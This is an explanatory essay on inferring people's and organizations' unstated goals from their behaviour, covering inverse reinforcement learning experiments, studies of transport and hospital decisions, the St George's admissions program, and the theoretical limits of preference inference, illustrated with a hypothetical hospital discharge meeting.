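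The robot had no instructions in the apple test. The basket had been empty and now held two apples, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted apples in it and went to pick more. Neither penalty could produce this behaviour, because both only discourage change.

In the battery test, one of two batteries was gone and the train was running. The robot correctly inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and it put in the remaining battery when needed, even when its instruction mentioned only the door. It also wrongly inferred that she disliked batteries, because using a battery to run the train looks nearly the same as running the train to get rid of a battery. The mistake did no harm in this test, but an agent that read a hospital's accounts the same way might infer that the hospital dislikes money, when it actually spends money to treat patients.

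The method clearly failed with the distant vase, which stood on the robot's route but far from Alice's. Alice wouldn't have broken it on any sensible path, whether or not she cared about it, so the robot gave it almost no weight and walked through it. Either penalty would have kept the robot from breaking the vase.

Oddly, the robot did better with the vase outside Alice's path when Shah and colleagues didn't tell it where she had started. It then considered every starting point, including some from which her shortest path ran through that vase. It avoided the vase because it had, in effect, inferred detours she may never have made. Not knowing her starting point also weakened its conclusion about the vase that really had been in her way.

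People in hospitals have many preferences that they have never had to act on. Perhaps nobody at the invented hospital has ever tried to send patients home at four in the morning, so there is no rule against it and no record of anyone going to any trouble to avoid it. An agent with a discharge target may be the first to have a reason to try. Almost everyone would mind, but the agent would find no evidence of that in the ward's past conduct.

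### What the robot had to know in advance

Shah and colleagues called their own assumptions unrealistic. They gave their robot the room's dynamics, meaning what each action would do. Without that, it couldn't have distinguished the features Alice was responsible for from those that would have been there anyway. They also chose the features by hand, so "number of broken vases" was already on the list. And the rooms were small enough for a computer to go through every possible state.

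*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed some of these requirements by training neural networks to find features for themselves and to estimate, from a given state, what probably happened just before it. The program simulates backwards from the present to a plausible past, then forwards again as a person with the current candidate reward would act. If the forward simulations break a vase that is whole in the present, the candidate must be wrong, and the program adjusts it until the backward and forward simulations agree.

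In a physics simulator, the program was given one snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, including the speed of its joints. It learned to balance fairly well, though it sometimes fell on its back. For running backwards, a program trained on the true reward scored 13,361. Lindner and colleagues' method, given one snapshot, scored 5,730, and a crude rule that rewarded resemblance to the snapshot scored 12,443. On balancing a pendulum, the crude rule scored 6 out of 1,000 and the full method scored 303. Rewarding resemblance is therefore enough for some tasks, but useless for others unless the method also considers how the observed state came about.

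The method still needs a simulator, and no simulator can model a hospital ward. It also sometimes needed hand-picked features. When Lindner and colleagues returned to the original grid rooms, they used the old feature list because a network couldn't have learned from the two doors' appearance that they mattered. A network would have just as little reason to pick out a fifteen-minute gap in a discharge record.

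Lindner and colleagues name two further problems that matter more for organizations. First, a messy room doesn't show how clean Bob would like it to be if he has been too busy to tidy up. Second, their model assumes that one person produced the present state, but in realistic settings many people act at once and constrain one another. The truce between sales and marketing at the machinery firm arose in this way, and a method that assumes a single person would attribute it to someone who wanted exactly that compromise.

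More recent work drops other assumptions. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), a robot has to use a person's past arrangements and what is on the shelves now to infer where she would want new objects, without asking her. This is particularly hard when several places would suit her. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) uses a language model to infer a preference from someone's past behaviour, drawing on the model's general knowledge of what people tend to want. However, the model picks the preference from a list in the prompt of all the possible ones. If the hospital could write such a list for its wards, it would have few unstated goals left to infer.

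Inferring unstated requirements without a list was still difficult for AI models in early 2026. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simple-looking requests with unstated requirements that an agent could discover by exploring its surroundings. The best model passed 48.3 percent of them. Developers have released stronger models since.

### What keeping a practice costs

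The vase calculation is far too simple to give the agent a trustworthy number for the discharge meeting, but it shows what would raise or lower that number, starting with how much extra effort the detour takes.

| Cost of the detour | P(detour) if she cares | P(detour) if she doesn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (the detour is the nicer way) | 0.9997 | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0.998 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
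| 2 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 49 |

When a detour takes no extra effort, people who don't care still take it half the time, so taking it is only weak evidence that someone cares. If the detour passes a pleasant window, almost everyone takes it, so it is almost no evidence. A detour that takes a lot of effort is strong evidence because people who don't care almost never take it.

The relevant cost is the cost of keeping the practice minus the cost of ending it, for whoever could have ended it. The discharge meeting looks costly, and so informative, because it stops unless two people turn up, whereas a vase stays whole if everyone leaves it alone. But suppose holding the meeting costs the nurse 2 and dropping it would cost her 4, because she would have to fight the pharmacy over it. The net cost of keeping the meeting is then −2, as in the top row, and her attendance is almost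 no evidence that she values the check. By this calculation, a truce can make a routine look well supported when the people in it are mainly avoiding a quarrel.

The agent can also check whether the routine changes when time is scarce. Fifteen minutes are much harder to spare on a day when the ward is two nurses short. If the pair still hold the full meeting on those days, they probably have a strong reason. If they cut it to two minutes whenever the ward is busy, the reason is probably weaker, or two minutes is enough to serve it. Even holding the full meeting is only evidence that they aren't indifferent to it, because a nurse who fears a reprimand would keep the meeting just as reliably as one who fears a drug interaction.

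How the meeting developed also matters. If it grew gradually from a question in a corridor, the staff made a series of choices that took little effort, each of which is weak evidence of their preferences.

### Repetition and fresh decisions

Suppose an observer sees the woman walk around the vase three times. If she decided afresh each time, the likelihood ratios multiply, and 8.2 × 8.2 × 8.2 is about 550. An observer who began by thinking that one person in five cares would now be more than 99 percent sure that she does. If she decided once and has walked that way out of habit ever since, she would have repeated the detour whether or not she still cared, so the later trips add no evidence and the ratio is still about 8.

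Most real cases are in between. If she reconsiders on one trip in ten and otherwise follows her habit, each further detour multiplies the ratio by only about 1.09. About 23 further detours would add as much evidence as one fresh decision.

Shah and colleagues' method doesn't account for habit, because it treats every step as a new choice. When they set it to assume that Alice had been in the room longer than she really had, the inference that she wanted the vase intact grew stronger, since she had apparently passed up more chances to break it. The inference that she wanted apples grew weaker, because collecting only two in a hundred steps suggested she didn't want them much. An agent that used the method on a hospital would take a routine's age as strong evidence of its value, even if nobody had thought about the routine for decades.

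Psychologists have good evidence that repetition weakens the link between what an animal does and what it currently wants. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then paired the food with illness, away from the lever. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing, but extensively trained rats kept going. An observer who only counted lever presses would have wrongly concluded that the extensively trained rats still wanted the food.

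People allow for habit when judging others' behavior, but probably not enough. Gershman and colleagues showed 264 people a map on which someone took the same route home either two or eight times before a shortcut opened. Only 6 percent of those who saw two trips expected the person to ignore the shortcut, compared with 14 percent of those who saw eight. Yet the researchers cite work on virtual mazes in which most people overlooked half of the new shortcuts after nine repetitions. A manager who assumes that colleagues must have a current reason for what they do every day also gives too little weight to habit.

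Gershman and colleagues point out that habits tend to settle on rewarding actions as long as the surroundings don't change, so a habit is some evidence of what worked when it formed.

The experiments concern individuals, so applying this to routines is an inference, and it could be wrong in either direction. A routine may involve even fewer fresh decisions than a habit, because one person can't drop it alone and new staff learn it as what the ward does. But a newcomer may be the first in years to ask what the meeting is for. If the ward discusses her question and decides to keep the meeting, the agent can count that as a fresh decision.

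At forty discharges a day, the hospital holds about 14,600 meetings a year, and the agent's data would show every one of them. Decisions to keep the meeting are harder to find. They might be in the minutes of a budget round in which someone proposed ending it, or in emails from the month when the record system changed. Other wards' meetings are separate evidence only if those wards decided independently. Three wards that each tried the meeting and chose to fund it are much better evidence than three that copied it from one another. By this reasoning, a two-year-old meeting that the ward kept through two serious attempts to cut it is better evidence than a twenty-year-old meeting that nobody has questioned.

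## What has been learned by inferring organizations' goals from their decisions?

Some organizations keep records of what they chose and what else they could have chosen. Researchers have used such records to estimate the goals of highway planners, an operating suite and intensive-care staff. A London medical school did something similar with its own admissions panel, mainly to save work.

### Choosing freeway routes

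In 1965, according to Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden*, a graduate student at Berkeley asked the economist Daniel McFadden for help with thesis data on where California's highway department had put its freeways. Economists knew how to study small changes in how much a shopper buys, but they had few tools for studying a department's choice of one route over others. McFadden had a solution by 1968. He published the theory in a 1975 paper, and *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (McFadden, 1976) applied it to the California Division of Highways.

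His method is to look for a rule that fits the organization's behavior, whether or not anyone in the division has written it down or even believes in it. As in the search for Alice's preferences, the researcher looks for the weights on each route's features that make the division's actual choices most probable.

Suppose, using invented figures, that two routes would save drivers the same amount of time, but one costs $5 million more and spares 100 homes. If the division chooses the expensive route about half the time in such cases, it is behaving as if sparing a home were worth $50,000. McFadden tested how the division implicitly valued indirect benefits and harms, which for a road can include noise and lost homes. He also tested for political influence. A researcher can test for this by adding a political fact about each route, such as whether the city council opposed it, and checking whether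 the choices become easier to predict.

A third test concerned how the division compared benefits with costs, since the method can change which route ranks higher. A route with benefits of $30 million and costs of $10 million has a higher benefit-cost ratio than one with benefits of $60 million and costs of $30 million (3 versus 2), but a smaller surplus ($20 million versus $30 million).

Annema, Frenken and colleagues (2017) review this research in *Relating cost-benefit analysis results with transport project decisions in the Netherlands*. They report McFadden's finding that economic criteria, particularly the ratio of benefits to costs, explained most of the routing decisions between 1958 and 1966. So an outsider with the division's figures could have roughly worked out its goals. This was probably an easy case, because engineers calculate benefits and costs explicitly.

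Even a good fit leaves room for other explanations. The two given here are inferences about studies of this kind, not findings about California. Planners who already favour a route may estimate its benefits generously, so that the choice influences the ratio. Politics can also affect which routes are drawn in the first place. If nobody draws a route through a rich neighbourhood, the recorded choices won't show that anyone protected it.

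Studies of other transport agencies mostly found a weaker connection. Fridstrom and Elvik (1997), in *The barely revealed preference behind road investment priorities*, examined how Norway's regional road administration ranked competing projects. Costs and benefits had only a marginal effect, and the models explained a fairly small share of the rankings. In Britain, Nellthorp and Mackie (2000), in *The UK Roads Review*, modelled the government's decisions on 68 road schemes. According to Annema and colleagues, Nellthorp and Mackie found no systematic relation between the decisions and benefit-cost ratios, but effects the government had not priced, such as noise and damage to the landscape, did help explain the decisions. An observer who tested only the ratio might have wrongly concluded that the government had no consistent goals, because the goals it was pursuing partly concerned these unpriced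 effects.

Annema and colleagues examined 454 variants of Dutch transport projects. They found no significant association between a variant's benefits minus its costs and whether politicians chose it, although proposals with a positive figure were less likely to be rejected outright. They left 50 road-pricing variants out of their models because including them distorted the results. Politicians had rejected all 50, even though 85 percent showed benefits greater than their costs. Excluding them was statistically sensible, but those rejections may be the clearest sign in the collection of something Dutch politicians wanted to avoid.

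The inferred goals also depend on whose decisions the researcher counts. Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2015) found in *Does Benefit-Cost Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?* that benefit-cost ratios strongly affected Swedish civil servants' choices of road projects but only weakly affected politicians' choices, and then only for small projects. A single set of weights for "the Swedish government" would describe neither group. In Sweden and Norway, governments tended to favour regions where they had strong electoral support.

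Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023), in *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, compared California's planned high-speed rail network with alternative designs and inferred that its planners, too, had a strong preference for winning votes. The project needed voters' approval in a 2008 referendum, so anyone who wanted to build it, for whatever reason, had to care about votes. The finding therefore doesn't show that California's planners had become more political since the 1960s.

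### Reserving an operating room

Hospitals must reserve an operating room before anyone knows how long the surgery will take. Reserving too much time leaves the room idle, while reserving too little means the operation overruns and the staff go home late. In *Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model*, Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla (2008) used 258 heart operations at one hospital to estimate how it weighed idle time against overruns. The model is named after a newspaper seller, who has to buy the day's papers before he knows how many he will sell.

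Consider adding one minute to a reservation. If the surgeon would have finished anyway, the extra minute is idle time. If not, it prevents a minute of overrun. A hospital that wants the lowest total cost should keep adding minutes until the expected loss equals the expected saving, which happens when

chance of finishing within the reserved time = overrun cost / (overrun cost + idle cost)

where both costs are per minute. Suppose the hospital reserves just enough time for 40 out of 100 similar operations to finish. One more minute for each would add about 40 minutes of idle time and prevent about 60 minutes of overrun. If the hospital thinks it has reserved the right amount, it must consider 40 idle minutes as bad as 60 minutes of overrun, so it weights idle time 1.5 times as heavily.

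Operations vary, so Olivares and colleagues first estimated the likely range of durations for each one from the procedure, the patient and the surgeon. They then used the position of the reserved time within that range to calculate the ratio of the cost of idle time to the cost of overruns. On average, the hospital reserved 338 minutes for operations that took 367. In one version of the model, the researchers assumed that the hospital knew things about its costs that they didn't, and got a median ratio of 1.79. In another, they assumed that the hospital made random errors around the best reservation, and got 1.56. Overall, the hospital seemed to treat idle time as about 60 percent more costly than overruns.

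This was odd, because overtime hours cost more than regular ones. Olivares and colleagues suspected that the forecasts were wrong. Operations that combined several procedures overran 75 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for single procedures, which suggests overconfidence about the difficult ones. Emergencies overran 54 percent of the time and other operations 64 percent. A surgeon can get an emergency onto the schedule by pointing to the patient's condition, but she has a reason to understate the length of other operations so that they fit into her allotted time.

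Olivares and colleagues also offer explanations for both patterns that don't involve bad forecasts. Complicated operations may need resources that are in heavy demand, so leaving them idle costs more. Emergencies often happen at night or on weekends, when an idle room matters less. The data can't distinguish a staff that dislikes idle time from one that is too optimistic. Suppose a reservation gives the surgeon a 40 percent chance of finishing in time, but she believes the chance is 65 percent. Given her belief, she is treating overruns as nearly twice as bad as idle time, but an observer who assumes her forecasts are accurate will infer that she considers idle time worse.

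The researchers could make progress only by taking one of the unknowns from earlier studies and solving for the other.

| What Olivares and colleagues assumed | What they then inferred |
|---|---|
| Forecasts are accurate | An idle minute costs about 1.6 times as much as a minute of overrun |
| Forecasts are 20 percent too low | An idle minute costs about half as much as a minute of overrun |
| A minute of overrun costs 75 percent more than an idle minute | Forecasts are about 15 percent too low |

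They consider the second estimate more realistic than the first, and note that it agrees with earlier research on staffing costs. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because they took the 20 percent partly from that research. They also warn against applying the numbers elsewhere, because this heart service had one operating room a day to itself and its surgeons very rarely did two operations in a row, which is unusual for a large hospital.

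An agent that accepted the first estimate would schedule operations even more tightly, believing the hospital wanted this. Nurses would then stay later because surgeons had been optimistic. The agent would do better to ask surgeons for their forecasts separately from their bookings. If it knew how optimistic they were, it could estimate the costs from the part of the reservations that optimism didn't explain.

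### Intensive care without the unusual cases

An observer might try to discard mistaken behaviour before inferring goals from the rest. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, did this with intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The records covered 4,488 patients with hypotension, or low blood pressure, and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They grouped the patients' vital signs and test results into 200 states and treated each decision, such as giving a drug to raise blood pressure, as an action.

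The researchers first used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate which states the clinicians were trying to reach. They then scored each patient's course of treatment by how far the clinicians' actions fell short of the best ones under that estimate. They discarded the worst-scoring half and ran the inference again, reasoning that a course of treatment with a few recognizable mistakes probably contains others that are harder to spot.

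For hypotension, the lowest rewards in the second round went to more obviously sick patients. In the 25 worst-rated states, the average level of one liver enzyme rose from about 400 to 813 units per litre. The inferred goals therefore looked more medically sensible. Discarding cases at random did not produce this trend. The sepsis results were less clear because the changes in reward had no consistent direction.

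Bovenzi and colleagues also used the inferred goals to look for unequal care. Among patients with hypotension, Black patients stood to gain more than White patients from the treatment the consensus favoured, and single patients more than married ones. Many units have no fixed protocol for hypotension, which may leave more room for bias. The same comparisons showed no significant differences for sepsis, which has more definite guidelines.

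The findings depend on how the researchers defined a mistake. They discarded cases in which the treatment departed from the consensus, regardless of how the patient fared. Patients in the discarded cases were not clearly more or less likely to die in the hospital. Bovenzi and colleagues reply, fairly, that death is a crude measure, and suggest looking at length of stay or the return to normal vital signs. They also show that low-scoring treatment tended to end in states with lower rewards, but they inferred those rewards from the clinicians' behaviour, so this is not much of an independent check.

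Discarding unusual cases also assumes that the record contains whatever the clinicians were responding to. Suppose 100 patients have the same vital signs, and 70 get a certain drug. The other 30 don't, because each has a heart condition that makes the drug dangerous, and the model leaves out that condition. In the first round, the researcher will probably infer that clinicians favour the drug. The researcher then discards the 30 cases as mistakes, and in the second round infers that clinicians favour it even more strongly.

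Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their first model learns from both good and bad decisions, and if that model is wrong, they may throw away the evidence that would have corrected it. They suggest discarding fewer cases at a time over more rounds, or discarding only those that score badly from many different starting points. These changes would make the result less dependent on one faulty run, but they would not reveal the heart condition.

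Likewise, an agent that excluded the ward's rare forty-minute discharge meetings as outliers would lose the ones that best show what these meetings are for.

### Admissions at St George's

Discarding unusual decisions can't help when the usual decisions are at fault. In the 1970s, a panel at St George's Hospital Medical School in London graded applicants to decide whom to interview. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a computer program to do this instead. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, explains that he wanted to save work and hoped to make selection more consistent. He analysed how the staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90 to 95 percent with the panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

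The panel had been marking down women and people from ethnic minorities, and the program learned to do the same. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. The school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or racial origin. After an inquiry, the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced the Race Relations Act, found the school guilty of discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson emphasize that the program introduced no new bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system".

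In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) describes how he discovered this in November 1986, when he was a senior lecturer at the school. He happened to pass an office where an administrator, William Evans, was running the program. Collier asked him to enter the applicant on the screen as male and Caucasian. The applicant scored 19, which was good enough for an interview. As a non-Caucasian woman, the same applicant scored 37, and the school would have rejected her. When Collier told Franglen that the program was illegal, Franglen answered, "It used to be worse." Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the commission.

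Lowry and Macpherson reject the defence that a foreign surname stood in for something relevant, such as poor English, because people who applied on that form would all have had a good command of English. It is less clear whose preference the program had captured. Collier writes that many of the staff were racist and sexist, but he and Burke were staff too, and the law prohibited what the panel was doing. Compared with other schools, St George's would also have looked unusually fair, because it admitted more minority students than most of its London rivals. About 12 percent of its students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School.

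Franglen's program copied the panel's gradings without working out the reasons for them, but its scores accurately summarized whom the panel preferred, and that preference was illegitimate. The program's high correlation with the panel's gradings couldn't reveal the problem. If Franglen had removed surnames and birthplaces, the correlation would presumably have fallen, making the program look worse. According to Collier, a senior committee also saw nothing wrong when it examined the program before the school adopted it, and when Evans raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep them confidential.

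The program did make the discrimination much easier to demonstrate. The panel would have noticed if asked to grade the same person twice, once as a white man and once as a black woman, but Collier could make that comparison with the program as soon as he knew what to ask. An agent that has learned from a ward's records how long each patient's discharge meeting usually lasts could run the same test on its own model by changing only the patient's surname. If the predicted meeting gets shorter, the chief nurse should know before anyone uses that prediction in a new schedule.

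## Why can the same routine fit opposite goals?

Collier could have typed invented applicants into the program at St George's to find out how it would treat anybody. If the hospital's AI agent could test the discharge ward in the same way, and learned what the nurse and the pharmacist would do in every possible situation, it still wouldn't know what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't infer a person's goals from their behaviour without also assuming something about how the person pursues those goals.

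### One meeting and three sets of goals

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's behaviour as the output of a planner, p, which turns her reward function, R (what she wants), into actions. The planner includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal, because a planner can ignore the goal and simply do what the person did.

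Three of their constructions fit the discharge meeting, which the staff can either hold or skip.

| Staff | Score for holding it | Score for skipping it | How they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, and value the check | 1 | 0 | Take the highest score | They hold it |
| Follow habit, and value nothing about it | 0 | 0 | Do what they always do | They hold it |
| Defeat their own aim | −1 | 0 | Take the lowest score | They hold it |

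People sometimes defeat their own aims, though nobody reliably picks the worst option. Perhaps the nurse and the pharmacist want what the agent wants, to get patients home sooner. They mistakenly think the meeting saves time by sparing them phone calls afterwards, when the calls would take only five minutes. An agent that ended the meeting would help these two and make no difference to staff who follow habit, but it would take something important away from staff who value the check.

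Watching for longer doesn't help the agent in this example, because it already knows everything the staff would do. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from other researchers to show that, whatever plan the agent chooses, under some goal consistent with all the behaviour that plan falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

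When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule does not eliminate the silly explanations in the table, because they are among the simplest.

They measure the complexity of a goal and planner by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Any pair that fits the staff's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Suppose that describing everything the staff do takes 10,000 characters. The habit explanation only adds that the staff want nothing and do all this anyway, so it might take about 10,050 characters. No other explanation that fits the behaviour could be much shorter.

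A realistic explanation would probably be longer, because it has to include how far the staff fall short of their goals, and when. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to include its size and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

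This last step is the weakest, and the paper presents it as a conjecture. Given any goal and planner, a program can describe the opposite goal and the opposite planner by adding two minus signs. The true explanation would therefore only tie with others for simplicity, even if the most compact description of people's behaviour is a program that describes the real goals and biases behind it. So simplicity is little help in telling staff who want to prevent drug errors from staff who want to cause them but choose actions that prevent them.

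Other definitions of simplicity don't solve the problem, including one that counts the program's running time as well as its length. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the goal and the planner should be about equally complicated. That would exclude all three rows of the table but still allow mixtures, such as staff who act from habit on weekdays and value the check at weekends. Someone could also invent a programming language in which the true explanation is a single character, but they would need to know that explanation beforehand.

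The observer can rule out some explanations by making assumptions about people, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The weak assumption that staff do better than chance at getting what they want eliminates the row in which they always choose the lowest score. It doesn't eliminate habit, because people acting only from habit have no goal they could fail to achieve. To eliminate habit, the observer would have to assume that nobody spends twenty staff hours a day on something they don't care about, which is often false of organizations.

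People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often reach the same conclusions, so they must share many of the assumptions. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. An AI agent trained on human writing has presumably picked up many of these assumptions. It could use them to conclude that nurses don't want to poison patients, but it is less likely to be able to work out from them whether one particular nurse still thinks a meeting is worth fifteen minutes.

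### What the clinicians saw and the record omits

So far we have assumed that the agent knows everything the staff knew. In practice it reads a record, which may leave out the reason behind a sensible decision, such as the heart condition that made a drug dangerous for some patients in intensive care.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who give one treatment to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and another to everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, the doctors will seem to choose the wrong treatment a quarter of the time, when they may have been right every time. Which explanation an observer prefers depends on whether they trust the data or the doctors. Benac and colleagues trust the doctors and ask how much information must be missing.

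The method first fits one reward function to all the cases, using only what the record contains. It then freezes that function, so that later adjustments account only for what the recorded data can't. For each case, it adds or subtracts reward for particular actions in particular situations, looking for the smallest adjustments that make the recorded actions look close to optimal. The average total size of these adjustments measures how much the record leaves unexplained, and is zero if the record explains everything.

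The researchers tried this on simulated travellers, on a cancer simulator with a monthly decision about chemotherapy, and on records of 1,684 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. In the simulations, they knew what they had hidden. The accuracy figures are the percentage of actions that the model matched, counting only actions at junctions for the travellers.

| Test | What the method could not see | Accuracy before adjustments | Accuracy after | Size of adjustments |
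|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travellers, one junction | One hidden fact | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Travellers, two junctions | One hidden fact that governs both | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| Travellers, two junctions | Two independent hidden facts | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Cancer simulator | One weak predictor | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Everything but the month and two tissue measures | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
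| Cancer simulator | Everything but the month | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | Only what the hospital never recorded | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Also the most useful measurements | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Everything but the time | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

The travellers example gives the clearest support for the measure, which roughly doubled when there were two hidden facts and stayed the same when one fact governed two decisions. In intensive care, adding measurements with little bearing on treatment hardly changed the result, so an agent can't fix this problem just by collecting more variables. Even with every recorded measurement included, the method needed sizeable adjustments. Benac and colleagues suggest that clinicians were responding to things the database lacks, such as what they noticed at the bedside.

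That interpretation depends on trusting the clinicians. Suppose two doctors treat identical patients differently only because they trained at different hospitals. The method would count this as missing information, even though the record lacks only the doctor's name. The result shows how much information the record must lack if the clinicians knew what they were doing, but the method can't test whether they did.

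It could still show an agent what to ask about. In the cancer simulator, the largest adjustments fell around the months when the recorded data predicted treatment worst. An agent could similarly look for discharges whose meetings ran longer or shorter than its data predicted. If many of them involved patients over eighty, it could ask the nurse about those patients and might learn that she checks whether they can read their labels.

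### When economists can recover a goal

Economists who study sequences of choices usually assume that people choose sensibly given what they know, which rules out self-defeating behaviour. Rawat and Rust explain in their survey that many goals still fit the same behaviour. If staff face ten situations with two options in each, an observer can learn ten independent numbers from their behaviour, one probability per situation, but a reward function has twenty, one for each option in each situation. The observer also doesn't know what the staff believe or how much they care about the future.

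There is even a formula for producing rival goals. Take any reward function r, and any function h that assigns a number to each state. Then

new reward = r + δ × (expected h of the next state) − (h of the current state)

leads to exactly the same behaviour, where δ is the weight people give to the next period compared with this one. The formula works by moving reward from one moment to another.

Suppose one group of staff lose 1 in effort by holding a meeting and gain 3 afterwards from knowing that the patient is safe. If they care about the future as much as the present, the meeting is worth 2 to them overall. A second group get no satisfaction from the patient's safety but gain 2 from the meeting itself, because they enjoy the conversation. Under the exponential choice rule, both groups would hold the meeting about 88 percent of the time. Then the hospital installs software that makes every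 patient equally safe with or without a meeting. The staff who care about safety now lose 1 by meeting, so they would meet only about 27 percent of the time, while those who enjoy the conversation would still meet about 88 percent of the time.

So a model can fit the past perfectly and be badly wrong about the effect of a change, which is what an agent planning a redesign most needs to know. Rawat and Rust set out what would be enough to avoid this:

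- The observer knows what people believe about the consequences of their actions, and how much weight they give to the future.
- The observer also knows the form of the reward function up to a few unknown numbers, or else knows the reward for one action in every situation. Economists call this the anchor.
- Alternatively, the observer sees the same people in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. This determines the rewards up to a constant.

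Good anchors are hard to find. Rawat and Rust describe research on serialized fiction in which readers could always quit, so the researchers set the value of quitting at zero and worked out the value of reading on. An agent might similarly assume that staff gain nothing once a patient has left the ward. That assumption rules out their caring about what happens to the patient at home, so the agent would have to conclude that they hold the meeting because they enjoy it.

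The software creates a second environment that easily separates the two groups, but only because we assumed that both choose sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann emphasize that observing people in more environments doesn't remove the ambiguity, because a planner that ignores goals can prescribe a different action in each one. A habit might happen to fade in the same month that the software made the check redundant. Few people would believe that, but their disbelief is also a normative assumption, though a fairly safe one.

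An agent may not need to know the whole reward function, because Rawat and Rust report that some predictions hold under every goal that fits the data. For example, if the agent only wants to move the meeting from two o'clock to eleven, staff who value safety and staff who enjoy the conversation would probably both accept the change.

### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

In 2025, bloggers and their readers had much the same argument, without the mathematics, about Stafford Beer's phrase "the purpose of a system is what it does". Beer was a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organizations. He had used the phrase since the 1970s, and in his address *What is cybernetics?*, Beer (2002) offered it as a better starting point than assumptions about people's good intentions. In a 1979 book, he concluded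 from the poor service near his home that the purpose of the railway was to discourage him from travelling by train. He admitted that this might be absurd, and added that it is the observer who attributes a purpose to a system, a view close to Armstrong and Mindermann's.

The blogger Scott Alexander thought the phrase "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID) was plainly wrong, and answered his critics in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (Alexander, 2025). One of his objections is that side effects aren't purposes. New York's buses emit carbon dioxide, but they exist to carry passengers. He imagines a city department that exists to emit carbon dioxide, with a network of pipes along which people sometimes ride motorcycles. Both organizations move people and produce emissions, but it is useful to be able to say that their purposes differ.

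Alexander also objects that systems can fail to achieve their goals. A cancer hospital may cure only two-thirds of its patients because cancer is hard to cure. To show that two-thirds isn't the aim, he proposes predicting how the hospital would respond to suggestions. If someone suggested a cheap and easy way to cure more patients, the hospital would eventually adopt it. If someone warned that the cure rate was about to reach 70 percent and suggested keeping it down by getting a good doctor to start drinking again, the hospital would fire that person.

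A commenter called Rob replied that Beer had spent his career listening to clients defend failing systems by restating what the systems were meant to do. Rob argued that people who know the results and carry on have tacitly accepted them. Alexander agreed that this would be a good answer to someone who used good intentions as a reason never to change anything, but doubted that many people do.

*Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes...* (Reddy, 2025) distinguished failures caused by hard constraints from failures caused by the way an organization is set up. An army in a stalemate with a strong enemy may have no better option. A civil service that says it loves innovation but rewards caution could change what it rewards, so its conduct is better evidence of its purpose than its statements. Reddy also asked whose intentions would count, since founders, leaders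 and staff often want different things.

An organization's incentives can also be a poor guide to its purpose, because they may be badly designed. A commenter made this point in response to *the purpose of a system is what it rewards*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. A political party that rewards its fundraisers might seem to exist for donations, when it wants the money in order to win power and change policy. Kerr's examples of organizations that reward what they hope to discourage support the same objection.

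Alexander is right that an observer can't treat all of a routine's effects as aims. The discharge meeting delays every patient by fifteen minutes, which nobody wants. His test of prediction also suits routines, because it concerns what people would do if they had a better option, and an observer can't learn that from the record of what they did.

Rob's argument is strong when people know what a routine does and could change it. If the chief nurse has seen the delay figures every month for two years and hasn't changed the meeting, she has probably decided that the meeting is worth the delay. But people often don't know what an unexplained routine does, and they can't tacitly accept results they have never noticed. The routines that an agent finds most puzzling are therefore the ones whose persistence is the weakest evidence of the organization's goals.

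Reddy's point helps explain why a routine continues. But if an agent learned that nurses attend the meeting to avoid a reprimand, it would still have to find out who set the rule and what they wanted from it.

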